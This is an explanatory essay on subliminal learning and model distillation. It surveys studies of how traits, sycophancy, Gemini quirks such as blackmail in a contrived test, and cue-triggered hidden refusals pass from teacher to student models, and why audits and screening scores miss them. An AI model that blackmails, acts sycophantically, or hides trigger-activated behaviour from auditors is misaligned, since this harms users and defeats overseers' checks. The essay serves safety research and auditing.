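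Cloud and colleagues found that the transfer occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model. In Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B, they found it for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

A much smaller experiment, also from the original study, makes the effect easier to analyse. Teacher and student start from the same random weights and have ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9, plus a few meaningless extra outputs. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student then learns to match only the teacher's extra outputs, on images of random noise. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, ran this 100 times with three extra outputs. Their students classified 55% of real digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although they had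 never trained on a digit or a label.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both networks start, and let the teacher's weights be θ₀ + εΔ, where Δ is the direction in which the teacher moved and ε is small. Let f(θ) list the network's outputs on the student's training inputs, and let J be the derivative of these outputs with respect to the weights at θ₀. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by approximately

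f(θ₀ + εΔ) − f(θ₀) ≈ εJΔ

The student reduces half the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's. The gradient of this loss at θ₀ is −εJᵀJΔ, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the student's weights by

δ = ηεJᵀJΔ

The inner product of this step with the teacher's direction is

δ·Δ = ηε‖JΔ‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher along Δ. If JΔ is not zero, a small enough step also brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out. This holds whatever the training inputs are.

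Suppose the teacher acquired a trait by taking a small gradient step on some loss L, so that Δ = −∇L. The student's step then changes L by about ∇L·δ = −ηε‖JΔ‖². The student therefore improves on L, or at least does not get worse, even though it was never trained on L.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, u and v. Its number output is u + v and its liking for owls is u. In the teacher, u is 1 higher, so Δ = (1, 0) and the number output is also higher. Training the student to match only this output raises both weights, because the output depends equally on them. The student's liking for owls therefore increases, even though nothing in its training concerned owls.

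If the teacher's change is instead Δ = (1, −1), the number output stays the same and the student learns nothing. If Δ = (1, −2), the number output falls, so the student lowers both weights. This brings it closer to the teacher overall, but its liking for owls falls while the teacher's rose. The guarantee therefore covers the teacher's whole training loss, and a particular trait can still move in the opposite direction from the teacher's. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks, but the theorem does not support its inference that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait.

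The theorem also explains how a common starting point helps with identifiability. The teacher is close to θ₀, but most other weight settings that compute its function, such as those with its neurons reordered, are far away. A student that starts at θ₀ and takes small steps already has its neurons in the teacher's order, so the reordered copies create no ambiguity. Changing the weights along a continuous symmetry does not affect the outputs, so the student's step has no component in that direction.

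The student does not need exactly the same weights to inherit the trait. If we reordered its neurons before training, gradient descent would make the same changes in the new order, and the student would acquire the same trait. Rescaling the neurons might not preserve this result, because gradient descent would then take relatively larger steps in some weights and smaller ones in others, which could make the inner product negative.

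This guarantee does not hold for an independently trained student. Its outputs already differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and much of its training reduces those differences. Its outputs also depend on its weights through a different derivative, J′, so the trait contributes J′ᵀJΔ to its step instead of JᵀJΔ, and J′ᵀJΔ can point in any direction relative to Δ.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) prove a related result for teachers with a system prompt. The prompt that generated the data fits the data at least as well as any other prompt, and under mild conditions it fits better than all others. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered samples and access to the original model. In practice, their search method found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It sometimes succeeded with data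 from which a student had learned no preference, so data can contain information about the teacher's preference even when the student does not acquire it.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers a student that takes one small training step on the numerical outputs of a teacher whose weights have changed slightly. Real students take thousands of steps and often learn from filtered samples of text. In the owl experiment, a prompt gave the teacher its preference without changing its weights. The theorem applies to such a teacher only if the prompt has roughly the same effect as a small change in the weights.

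Even with the same starting weights, the student can learn only what affects the outputs it is trained to match. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, tested this with networks that classify both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the weights the teacher had before this training, and learned to match only the teacher's digit scores on digit images. Zhang and Chen then compared how often the student and teacher confused the two kinds of clothing.

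A shared starting point is not enough for a student to inherit a trait from its teacher. The student's rate of confusion was 41% of the teacher's in a network with four hidden neurons, close to zero in two convolutional networks, and 95% in a simulated quantum network. To explain the differences, Zhang and Chen calculated the smallest weight change that would reproduce the teacher's change in digit scores, then measured how much of the teacher's tendency to confuse the clothing this change accounts for. It was about 11% in the four-neuron network and 73% in the quantum one, the same order as the students' confusion rates.

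### How small steps add up

Four studies from 2026 try to explain what happens over a full training run.

At each training step in the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the gradient direction that would best match the teacher's extra outputs with the one that would best improve digit classification. The average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, so the two directions were almost perpendicular. But the similarity was positive on 78% of steps, and the small gains accumulated. When they removed the shared component from each step where the similarity was positive, accuracy fell from 55% to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that the small alignment caused the transfer, at least in this network.

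In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) explain why the alignment can persist. For a single step from a shared start, the effect on the digit scores can't be harmful because it involves a matrix multiplied by its own transpose. As the networks change, the two factors no longer match exactly and the guarantee no longer holds, but Li and colleagues argue that a helpful part remains. They also find that increasing the number of extra outputs transmits more of what the teacher learned, since each output reveals another aspect of the hidden layer.

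Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, instead describe what a language model student ends up with. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction. Blank and colleagues calculated the average change that an animal prompt makes to the teacher's activations, and tested its role in three ways:

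- When they removed this vector from the teacher while it wrote numbers, its students acquired almost none of the preference.
- When they added the vector to a teacher with no animal prompt, its students did acquire the preference.
- Fine-tuning gave the student a similar vector of its own, and undoing the change along that vector removed more than half of the preference.

Adding a fixed vector to the activations is similar to changing a layer's biases, so this account also suggests why a theorem about weights could apply to a prompted teacher. It also helps explain which traits transfer. Prompts about raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs produced vectors that did not make the model prefer those animals, and students did not learn those preferences either.

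Here a student seems to recover part of its teacher's internal state from outputs alone. But students also learned random vectors that had no clear effect on behaviour, so a student can copy an internal change without showing a recognisable trait. The preference that remained in the third test also suggests that the mechanism involves more than a single vector.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trace the signal from individual training examples. For each response, they measure a "preference gap", which is how much higher the model's log-probability of writing it is with the trait prompt than with neutral prompts. For responses from a teacher with the trait prompt, the average gap equals a KL divergence, so it is never negative. Training on many such responses makes the student drift towards behaving as if it had the prompt.

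The gap of a single example barely predicted the effect of training on it, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. When the examples were sorted into ten groups by gap and a student was trained on each group for 200 steps, the correlation between a group's average gap and the student's drift was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this increase comes from averaging, which removes noise, so not all of it is evidence of accumulation. In a more direct test, penalising drift along the trait direction during training cut the rate of harmful answers from 29.55% to 6.45%.

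These accounts are largely compatible. Gradient alignment describes the individual training steps, drift describes their sum, and the steering vector describes the result inside the model. But studies disagree about the conditions transfer requires. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain gradient descent and concluded that optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight, are necessary. Nief and colleagues attribute the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns a simple correction to each weight matrix. In their Qwen experiments, transfer was strongest for corrections of intermediate complexity and vanished when they trained all the weights. A later study of smaller models found transfer with plain gradient descent on all the weights, so neither condition is necessary in general.

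Nief and colleagues also found that whether a student shows an inherited trait can depend on the system prompt. They trained a Qwen student on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in up to 98% of its answers. With Qwen's default prompt, it did so in about 1%. Someone who tested only the default prompt would have concluded that the trait had not transferred.

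There is also evidence that the signal depends on accidental features of the weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that adding the same random noise to the teacher's and student's weights made the transfer considerably stronger. The paper notes that this does not prove that accidental features carry the whole signal in an ordinary model.

### Transfer between different models

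Cloud and colleagues' theorem and their failures to transfer traits between different models suggested that teacher and student must start from the same weights. The theorem shows only that, under its assumptions, a shared start is enough for one helpful training step. In October 2026, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo) showed that a shared start is not necessary.

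They used Pythia and OLMo, families of small research models whose members differ in known ways, which let them separate two meanings of "shared initialisation". In the first, two models start pretraining from the same random weights but see different data, so they end up with different weights. In the second, teacher and student are both copies of one pretrained model, as in the owl experiment.

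Tang and colleagues used many training settings to train students on numbers from teachers with a preference for a particular animal. They counted the students that gave that animal a higher probability than every control student did. The control students' teachers had no such preference. The last column gives the median gain among only the students that passed this test, so a typical student gained less.

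| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: same random start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: different random start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same pretrained model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: same random start, different data | 37% | 2.1 |
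| OLMo: different random start, same data | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row is statistically significant. Between Pythia and OLMo, for example, 774 students beat all the controls, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 229. So a student can inherit traits without sharing its teacher's random start, data order, training data, size or architecture.

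Sharing pretrained weights still makes by far the largest difference. Sharing only the random initial weights helped in Pythia but not in OLMo, and sharing the data order did not help. All the pairs had the same or compatible tokenizers, so the study does not show whether transfer can occur between models with incompatible ones. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language, which developers would normally avoid.

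Part of the signal may be simple enough for different models to pick up. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random numbers that had the same frequencies but no meaningful order. This preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia models that shared their weights with the teacher, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier work on larger models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect, so the importance of frequencies varies between models.

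Tang and colleagues also tried on-policy distillation, where a student writes text and learns from the teacher's probabilities on that text. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and students that shared the teacher's weights had no consistent advantage. But the teacher's probabilities include those for words such as "bear", even if the text never mentions an animal. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one almost disappeared when Tang and colleagues removed the animal names from the loss. These students may therefore have learned much of the preference directly from the teacher's probabilities for animal names.

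Models also differ in how well they transmit and acquire preferences. A Pythia teacher from very early in pretraining could pass on a preference to students from later stages, but later teachers passed on almost nothing to the early student. A failed transfer in one direction is therefore weak evidence that transfer in the other direction would fail.

### Quirks that pass to Gemini

The experiments so far gave teachers artificial preferences. In June 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that some of Gemini's own quirks pass through distillation. The company uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model on example answers, to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, the researchers found that models with only pretraining and SFT behaved very much like the finished Gemini models on safety tests. They therefore looked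 for the source of three quirks in the SFT data:

- date confusion, or doubting that the year is really 2026
- blackmail in a contrived test scenario
- negative emotion when a user repeatedly says the model is wrong

In the main experiment, from Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, researchers trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on answers to 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo 3, an open model without these quirks. They varied only the source of the answers. The student showed date confusion and blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did not when trained on Olmo's original answers, which came from other models. The researchers also tried answers from Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, and found that students tended to score higher on these behaviours when their teachers did.

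The researchers then tried to remove the quirks by filtering the training data. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. Dropping these prompts had almost no effect on date confusion, but replacing the teacher's answers to them with Olmo's removed it. The results were the same for blackmail, using 540 prompts whose answers involved role-play. Replacing an answer gives the student an example of different behaviour, whereas after dropping it, the student's behaviour on similar prompts depends on what it learned from the teacher's other answers. This could explain why filtering failed even if no single remaining answer shows the quirk clearly.

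The researchers count the results as evidence against subliminal learning because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different weights. Tang and colleagues' later results weaken this argument. A better reason to treat the two effects separately is that the teacher's answers were ordinary text on many subjects and could contain mild forms of a quirk. The researchers suspect, for instance, that Gemini blackmails in the test because it is inclined to role-play, and a student could learn that inclination from visible examples. They have not identified which features of the remaining data transmit the quirks.

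### Traits that did not transfer

In the same experiments, by contrast, negative emotion fell when the prompts were changed from Gemini's own to Olmo's, but changing the teacher made little difference. The researchers suggest that the Olmo prompts may contain too little about how to behave under repeated criticism, in which case the student falls back on behaviour learned in pretraining.

Political censorship is another natural case. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on financial reasoning written by the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Flash. They then asked it about politically sensitive events in China, such as the Great Leap Forward famine, and similar events elsewhere, such as the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four other language models rated how censored each answer was, from 0 to 100.

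On 76 pairs of political questions, DeepSeek's answers about China scored 45 points higher for censorship than its answers about other countries. For the student, GPT-OSS, the gap was 0.4 points before distillation and −1.4 points afterwards, so its financial reasoning had improved without it becoming more censored. CTGT, the company that ran the test, promotes its own distilled models, but it has published the questions and the evaluation code.

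This student, GPT-OSS, differed from the Gemini students in several ways, and the experiment can't show which of them mattered. It came from a different developer than its teacher, and its training covered only finance, where the teacher may have had little to censor. It was also a finished assistant that already answered questions about China. The Gemini students started as pretrained models with no settled way of answering, so their teachers' examples had more influence on them.

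## What can an audit of a distilled or imitated model establish?

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of training their models on the outputs of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. In their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026), the agencies put the scale at billions of tokens since at least late 2024. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and pointed out that US companies distil models too.

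Both governments accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) gave the example of Google, which distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is about copying without permission. Wright (2026), in *What Is AI Model Distillation?*, describes the legal rules as unsettled. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that a bill a House committee advanced in April would publicly list the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

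An auditor of an accused company's model has to decide how much of the testing done on its supposed teacher applies to it. But the advisory names 12 models as sources for DeepSeek alone, so there may be no single teacher to compare with. Its list covers copying up to mid-2025, yet includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later that year. The agencies also advise US companies to subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, so a student may have learned from answers unlike those the teacher's testers saw.

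### Three tempting inferences

An auditor can infer that a student is safe from its teacher's safety only if the student's training data included the safe behaviour, the student learned it, and nothing else in its training undid it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of these exchanges were about coding, tool use and reasoning. Such data probably contain few refusals to help with weapons, so a student would have little chance to learn when to refuse.

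Anthropic concludes that copied models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. This prediction is plausible, but the company reports no tests of the copies. In Google DeepMind's work, student models picked up some of their teachers' quirks from answers to ordinary prompts, so a student can acquire traits that aren't apparent in its training data. A student's developer can also add its own safeguards. The teacher's safety record therefore doesn't show whether a copy is safe.

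Passing the teacher's tests shows that a student works the same way only if the tests rule out every other mechanism that the student's training could have produced. The uniqueness theorems do this for some small networks, but they need exact agreement on every input, and benchmarks fall far short of that. In an April memo quoted by Defense One (2026), the White House warned that copies "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" without matching the original's full performance. Passing the same tests is better evidence of a shared mechanism if the student started from the teacher's weights, as Minitron did, but then most of the evidence comes from the inherited weights.

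The auditor might also infer that a flaw found in one model exists in the other. This assumes that both models acquired the flaw from a common source and that the same inputs expose it in both. However, a teacher's flaw may never show up in the data it generates for the student, and a student's flaw may come from data unrelated to the teacher. The inference is easy to check by running the prompts that expose the flaw in one model on the other. If the second model also fails, it has the flaw, but passing doesn't rule the flaw out, because slightly different prompts may still trigger a version of it.

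### What a clean test run shows

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 prompts independently from some distribution, such as the questions customers ask, and the model handles all of them safely. If its true failure rate on that distribution is p, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.03%. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate on that distribution is below about 0.03%. In general, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n prompts without a failure is about 3/n.

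If customers send a million such prompts a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300 failures a day, so even this good result may not be good enough. The limit also rests on assumptions that are easy to break:

- If the 10,000 prompts come from 100 templates and every prompt from a template gets the same result, the auditor has really run 100 tests, and the limit rises to 3%.
- If the grader misses half of all failures, the limit doubles to 0.06%.
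- If customers start asking different questions, the limit no longer applies.

A sample of this size is unlikely to include a rare trigger. If one prompt in a million triggers a hidden behaviour, the probability that 10,000 prompts include one is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1%. A 95% chance of including at least one would require about three million prompts. The 0.03% limit is still correct, since the model fails on only 0.0001% of ordinary prompts. But someone who knows the trigger can make the model fail every time, and the failure rate on ordinary prompts doesn't measure that risk.

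Knowledge of the teacher helps most here. If auditors can use a flaw in the teacher to choose what kind of prompt to try, and one in a thousand such prompts contains the trigger, then 10,000 of them will almost certainly include it. But these prompts no longer represent ordinary use, so finding no failures doesn't put an upper limit on the failure rate customers will see.

The same arithmetic applies to comparisons between two models. If teacher and student agree on 10,000 independent prompts, they probably disagree on less than 0.03% of prompts from the same distribution. Testing every input is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens.

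### Which hidden behaviours survive distillation

Two studies from autumn 2026 measured what student models inherit from a teacher model with a hidden behaviour. In both, the teacher refuses a harmless request if the prompt contains a particular cue and otherwise answers normally.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Gemma students on data that contained no examples of the hidden refusal. Some students learned from text sampled from the teacher, and others from the teacher's probabilities for its 1,000 most likely tokens at each position. The text was either sequences of numbers or answers to ordinary questions.

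The teachers refused nearly every prompt with the cue. Students trained on sampled text refused 1% to 2% of them, no more often than before distillation. Students trained on probabilities refused 10% when the text was numbers and 31% when it was ordinary answers. These are averages over four cues and four students, and the highest rate was 85.5%. For the cue that transferred best, students that started from the same base model as their teacher refused more often than smaller students did (69% versus 19% for Qwen, and 85.5% versus 56.5% for Gemma). The comparison can't separate the effects of shared weights and size.

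Mansurov and colleagues attribute the gap between text and probabilities to how much information each carries. When the cue is absent, the teacher's sampled answers look like a normal model's, but its probabilities may still differ slightly. Most of the experiments used a single training run, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the overall difference between text and probabilities appeared in both model families.

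The measurements depended heavily on how the researchers identified a refusal. A search for the teacher's exact refusal sentence found no matches in the students' answers, even in the setting where a language model judge counted refusals on 85.5% of the prompts, because the students worded their refusals differently. An auditor who searched only for the teacher's sentence would have reported that nothing had transferred.

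Mansurov and colleagues also tested whether students inherit benchmark knowledge. They trained teachers on questions from GPQA, a science benchmark, and then distilled them using the same unrelated data. The students' average score rose by 2 to 5 points with every type of training data, including sampled numbers. The evidence for numbers is weak, because they ran a control for only one student and the difference was small. Numbers from a teacher that had never seen the benchmark raised that student's score from 26.3% to 28.3%, while numbers from the benchmark-trained teacher raised it to 29.8%, a difference of three questions on a 198-question test. The difference was clearer with ordinary answers, which gave scores of 26.3% with the control teacher and 31.3% with the benchmark-trained one. A student's benchmark score can therefore partly reflect questions its teacher trained on, even if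 nobody can find those questions in the student's own data.

### Inherited from the teacher or learned from the data?

Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited or Learned?*, tested whether teacher and student respond to the same inputs when the student's training data do contain the cue, in 5% of the prompts. They calculated each model's selectivity, which is its refusal rate when the cue is present minus its refusal rate when an unrelated string takes the cue's place. Selectivity is close to 1 if only the real cue triggers refusal, and close to 0 if other strings trigger it just as often or if nothing does.

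Control students trained on the same prompts without a teacher. They learned from human-written answers, plus the fixed refusal wherever the cue appeared. The table gives average selectivity over three runs.

| Model family and position of the cue | Teacher | Distilled student | Control student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, random position | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen, end of prompt | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
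| Llama, random position | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama, end of prompt | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma, random position | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma, end of prompt | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the cue was at the end of the prompt, the distilled Llama students became much more selective than their teachers, but so did the control students. Both groups had learned the behaviour from the examples and would have done so with any teacher. When the cue was at a random position, the Gemma control students learned very little, so the distilled students' behaviour depended on the teacher.

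A fall in selectivity can mean that the flaw has faded or that it has spread. When the cue was at a random position, Qwen students refused on 16% of prompts with the cue, compared with 96% for their teachers, so the flaw mostly failed to transfer. Gemma students still refused on 79%, and their refusals for unrelated strings rose from 14% to 26%, so their flaw was broader than their teachers'.

Students also differed from teachers in where the cue worked. Gemma teachers trained with the cue at the end of the prompt also responded to it elsewhere, on 44% to 89% of prompts. Their students responded on 85% to 88% of prompts with the cue at the end but on only 10% to 14% with it elsewhere. An auditor who tested the cue only in the middle of prompts would have wrongly concluded that distillation had removed most of the problem.

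Sumit and colleagues advise auditors to run the same inputs on teacher and student, include unrelated strings and unmodified prompts for comparison, try the cue in several positions, and train a control student without the teacher. This seems sound, but the control student's results need careful interpretation. Qwen students trained only on the teacher's text, without its probabilities, had a selectivity of 0.40, compared with 0.01 for the control students. Both groups saw the same refusals on prompts with the cue, so the difference must come from the answers to ordinary prompts. Sumit and colleagues suggest that a student can fit a teacher's text more easily than human writing, which leaves more capacity for learning the few unusual examples. If so, the student's selectivity depended on having a teacher but did not come from copying the teacher's hidden behaviour.

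The two studies seem to disagree about students whose data never include the cue. Sumit and colleagues found that these students' selectivity was within 0.004 of zero, even though the students learned partly from probabilities. Scoring may explain some of the difference, because Sumit and colleagues counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal, and by that standard Mansurov and colleagues would have found nothing either. Mansurov and colleagues also compared prompts containing the cue only with prompts that lacked it, so some of their students' refusals may have been reactions to any odd string rather than to the cue itself.

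### Screening before training

An audit would be more useful if it could detect a hidden transfer before the student exists. In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, Madl (2026) finds that this is possible in a small, controlled case but not yet in language models. The proposed score, coverage, is the cosine similarity in weight space between the direction of the student's first training step and the direction the teacher moved when it acquired the trait.

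A positive coverage score doesn't guarantee that the student acquires a particular trait. In the two-weight model from the discussion of subliminal learning, number output is u + v and liking for owls is u. When the teacher's weights move by (1, 0), coverage is 0.71. When they move by (1, −2), coverage is 0.32, but the student's liking for owls falls.

In the experiment where students learn to classify digits from a teacher's meaningless extra outputs, coverage was a good predictor of how much would transfer, with a rank correlation of about 0.95. Calculating coverage requires the shared starting weights, the trained teacher's weights and the training data. Nobody outside the company that owns a frontier model has all of these.

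Coverage fails for language models' preferences for particular words. Madl trained students on teachers' outputs but left a company's name out of the loss, so the students never learned directly from the teachers' probabilities for that name. The students' probability for it still rose to 0.40 on average, about 2,500 times its earlier value. This happens because different tokens can have similar rows in the readout matrix. Suppose the rows for "owl" and "hawk" are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Training that moves the last layer's activations by (0.8, 0.6) raises the score of "hawk" by 1 and the score of "owl" by 0.8, even if "owl" never appears in the loss.

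This kind of transfer does not depend on a shared initialisation, so a score that compares directions from a shared starting point can't be a reliable warning of it. But Tang and colleagues found that shared weights made a large difference when students learned from sampled numbers, so the effect of initialisation depends on the training method as well as the trait. To remedy word preferences after training, an auditor with the student and its base model can look for tokens whose probability has risen abnormally. In one model, making the affected token's row perpendicular to similar rows removed the leak, while random edits of the same size did not.

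Neither approach worked for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. Madl left words that signal agreement or correction out of the loss, and students still acquired about 63% of the teacher's sycophancy. The change was mostly in the layers before the readout matrix, and four kinds of audit missed it in two model families.

Madl distinguishes three standards a screening score can meet: it correlates with transfer, it measures something that transfer depends on, or it has a fixed threshold with a known rate of missed cases in new models. Only a score that meets the last standard can justify approving a dataset, and Madl found no such score for any naturally occurring form of transfer. A low coverage score or a clean scan of the tokens gives false reassurance when used on the wrong kind of trait.

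### What more access adds

How much an auditor can learn depends on what the developer hands over.

| Access | What it makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers | Finding failures and limiting their rate on a chosen distribution | Misses rare triggers |
| Token probabilities | Measuring a small increase in the chance of a known bad answer | Requires knowing the answer and a prompt that raises it |
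| Weights | Intervening on activations, scanning for altered tokens, testing how fast the model relearns an ability | Several explanations may fit |
| Training records | Checking the initial weights and the data, training a control student | Records may be incomplete or false |

If a prompt makes a model produce a certain harmful sentence once in a million attempts, an auditor who samples its answers needs about three million attempts to be fairly sure of seeing it. With access to the model's output probabilities, the auditor can run the model once and calculate the chance of that sentence.

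Whether weights or records matter more depends on the claim. Weights are more useful for finding out whether a student still has a suppressed ability, because one can retrain the model and see how quickly the ability returns, as Lee, Foote and colleagues did. Records are more useful for finding out whether a behaviour came from the teacher. A control student trained on the same data without a teacher shows that a Llama student would have learned the same refusal anyway, which no inspection of the Llama student's weights would reveal. Records also show whether the student started from the teacher's weights, which affects nearly every inference from one model to the other.

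Black-box tests still have an advantage over inspecting weights or training records because they measure what the model does. An auditor has to interpret the weights and trust that the records are accurate. If the auditor sees the model fail, that finding holds whatever the training records imply.

Many of the Chinese models in the current disputes have public weights, so anyone can examine the alleged student. But outsiders can only send prompts to Claude or GPT and read the answers, so they can't compare activations in both models or transfer probes between them. Anthropic could do both with Claude. It also has logs of the exchanges it attributes to copiers, and could train its own student on them to see which behaviours the data pass on. Anthropic is therefore best placed to audit the alleged copies of Claude, but as the accuser it has an interest in the result.

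### Does a regulator need to know which model it is?

Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, challenges the assumption, common in rules about AI, that everyone can tell whether two systems are the same. The paper cites the EU AI Act, which requires "identification and traceability of the AI system". Glukhov argues that function can't identify a trained model. Tests can prove that two models are different but not that they are the same, because models that agree on every tested input may differ on the next one. Internal structure doesn't identify a model either, since reordering neurons or rotating internal vectors can change the weights without changing the function.

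Glukhov concludes that identity is a convention. A regulator who calls two models the same should specify whether this means they give the same answers within some tolerance on stated inputs, have the same weights after stated symmetries are removed, or came from the same training process.

The argument about structure proves less than the one about function. A registry could store a digital fingerprint of the file that holds a model's weights. Reordering the neurons would change the fingerprint without changing the model's behaviour, so the method is too strict for deciding whether two models are equivalent. It can still trace which file a hospital was running on a certain day. Fingerprints can't link a distilled copy to its teacher, because their weights usually all differ.

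Glukhov also sets out the opposing view that only behaviour matters, since engineers routinely replace one model with another that performs equally well. For many purposes this seems right. Suppose a shop uses a model to sort customers' emails into five folders. Next month's emails will resemble this month's, a misplaced email does little harm, and nobody gains much by hunting for an email that confuses the model. If a cheaper student sorts 10,000 recent emails correctly, the shop has good reason to switch, whatever the student's mechanism. A regulator also needs behavioural tests to compare two products' error rates.

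The case for relying on behaviour weakens when any of these conditions fails. A model that controls payments attracts people who will search for the rare input that makes it misbehave. If a model has access to a power grid, even one failure may be intolerable. And fine-tuning a model after the test may change it in ways that no one could predict from the test, as happened with Ger and Barak's networks.

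The right criterion also depends on what the regulator wants to do. To recall every product with a known flaw, it can test each product with the prompts that expose the flaw, whatever the model's origin. To decide whether a company copied a rival's model, it needs training records or access logs, because two models can give similar answers without either being a copy. To decide whether an updated model needs a new safety review, it could require one if results on a fixed set of tests change by more than a set tolerance, or if the developer has changed the teacher, the initial weights or the training data.
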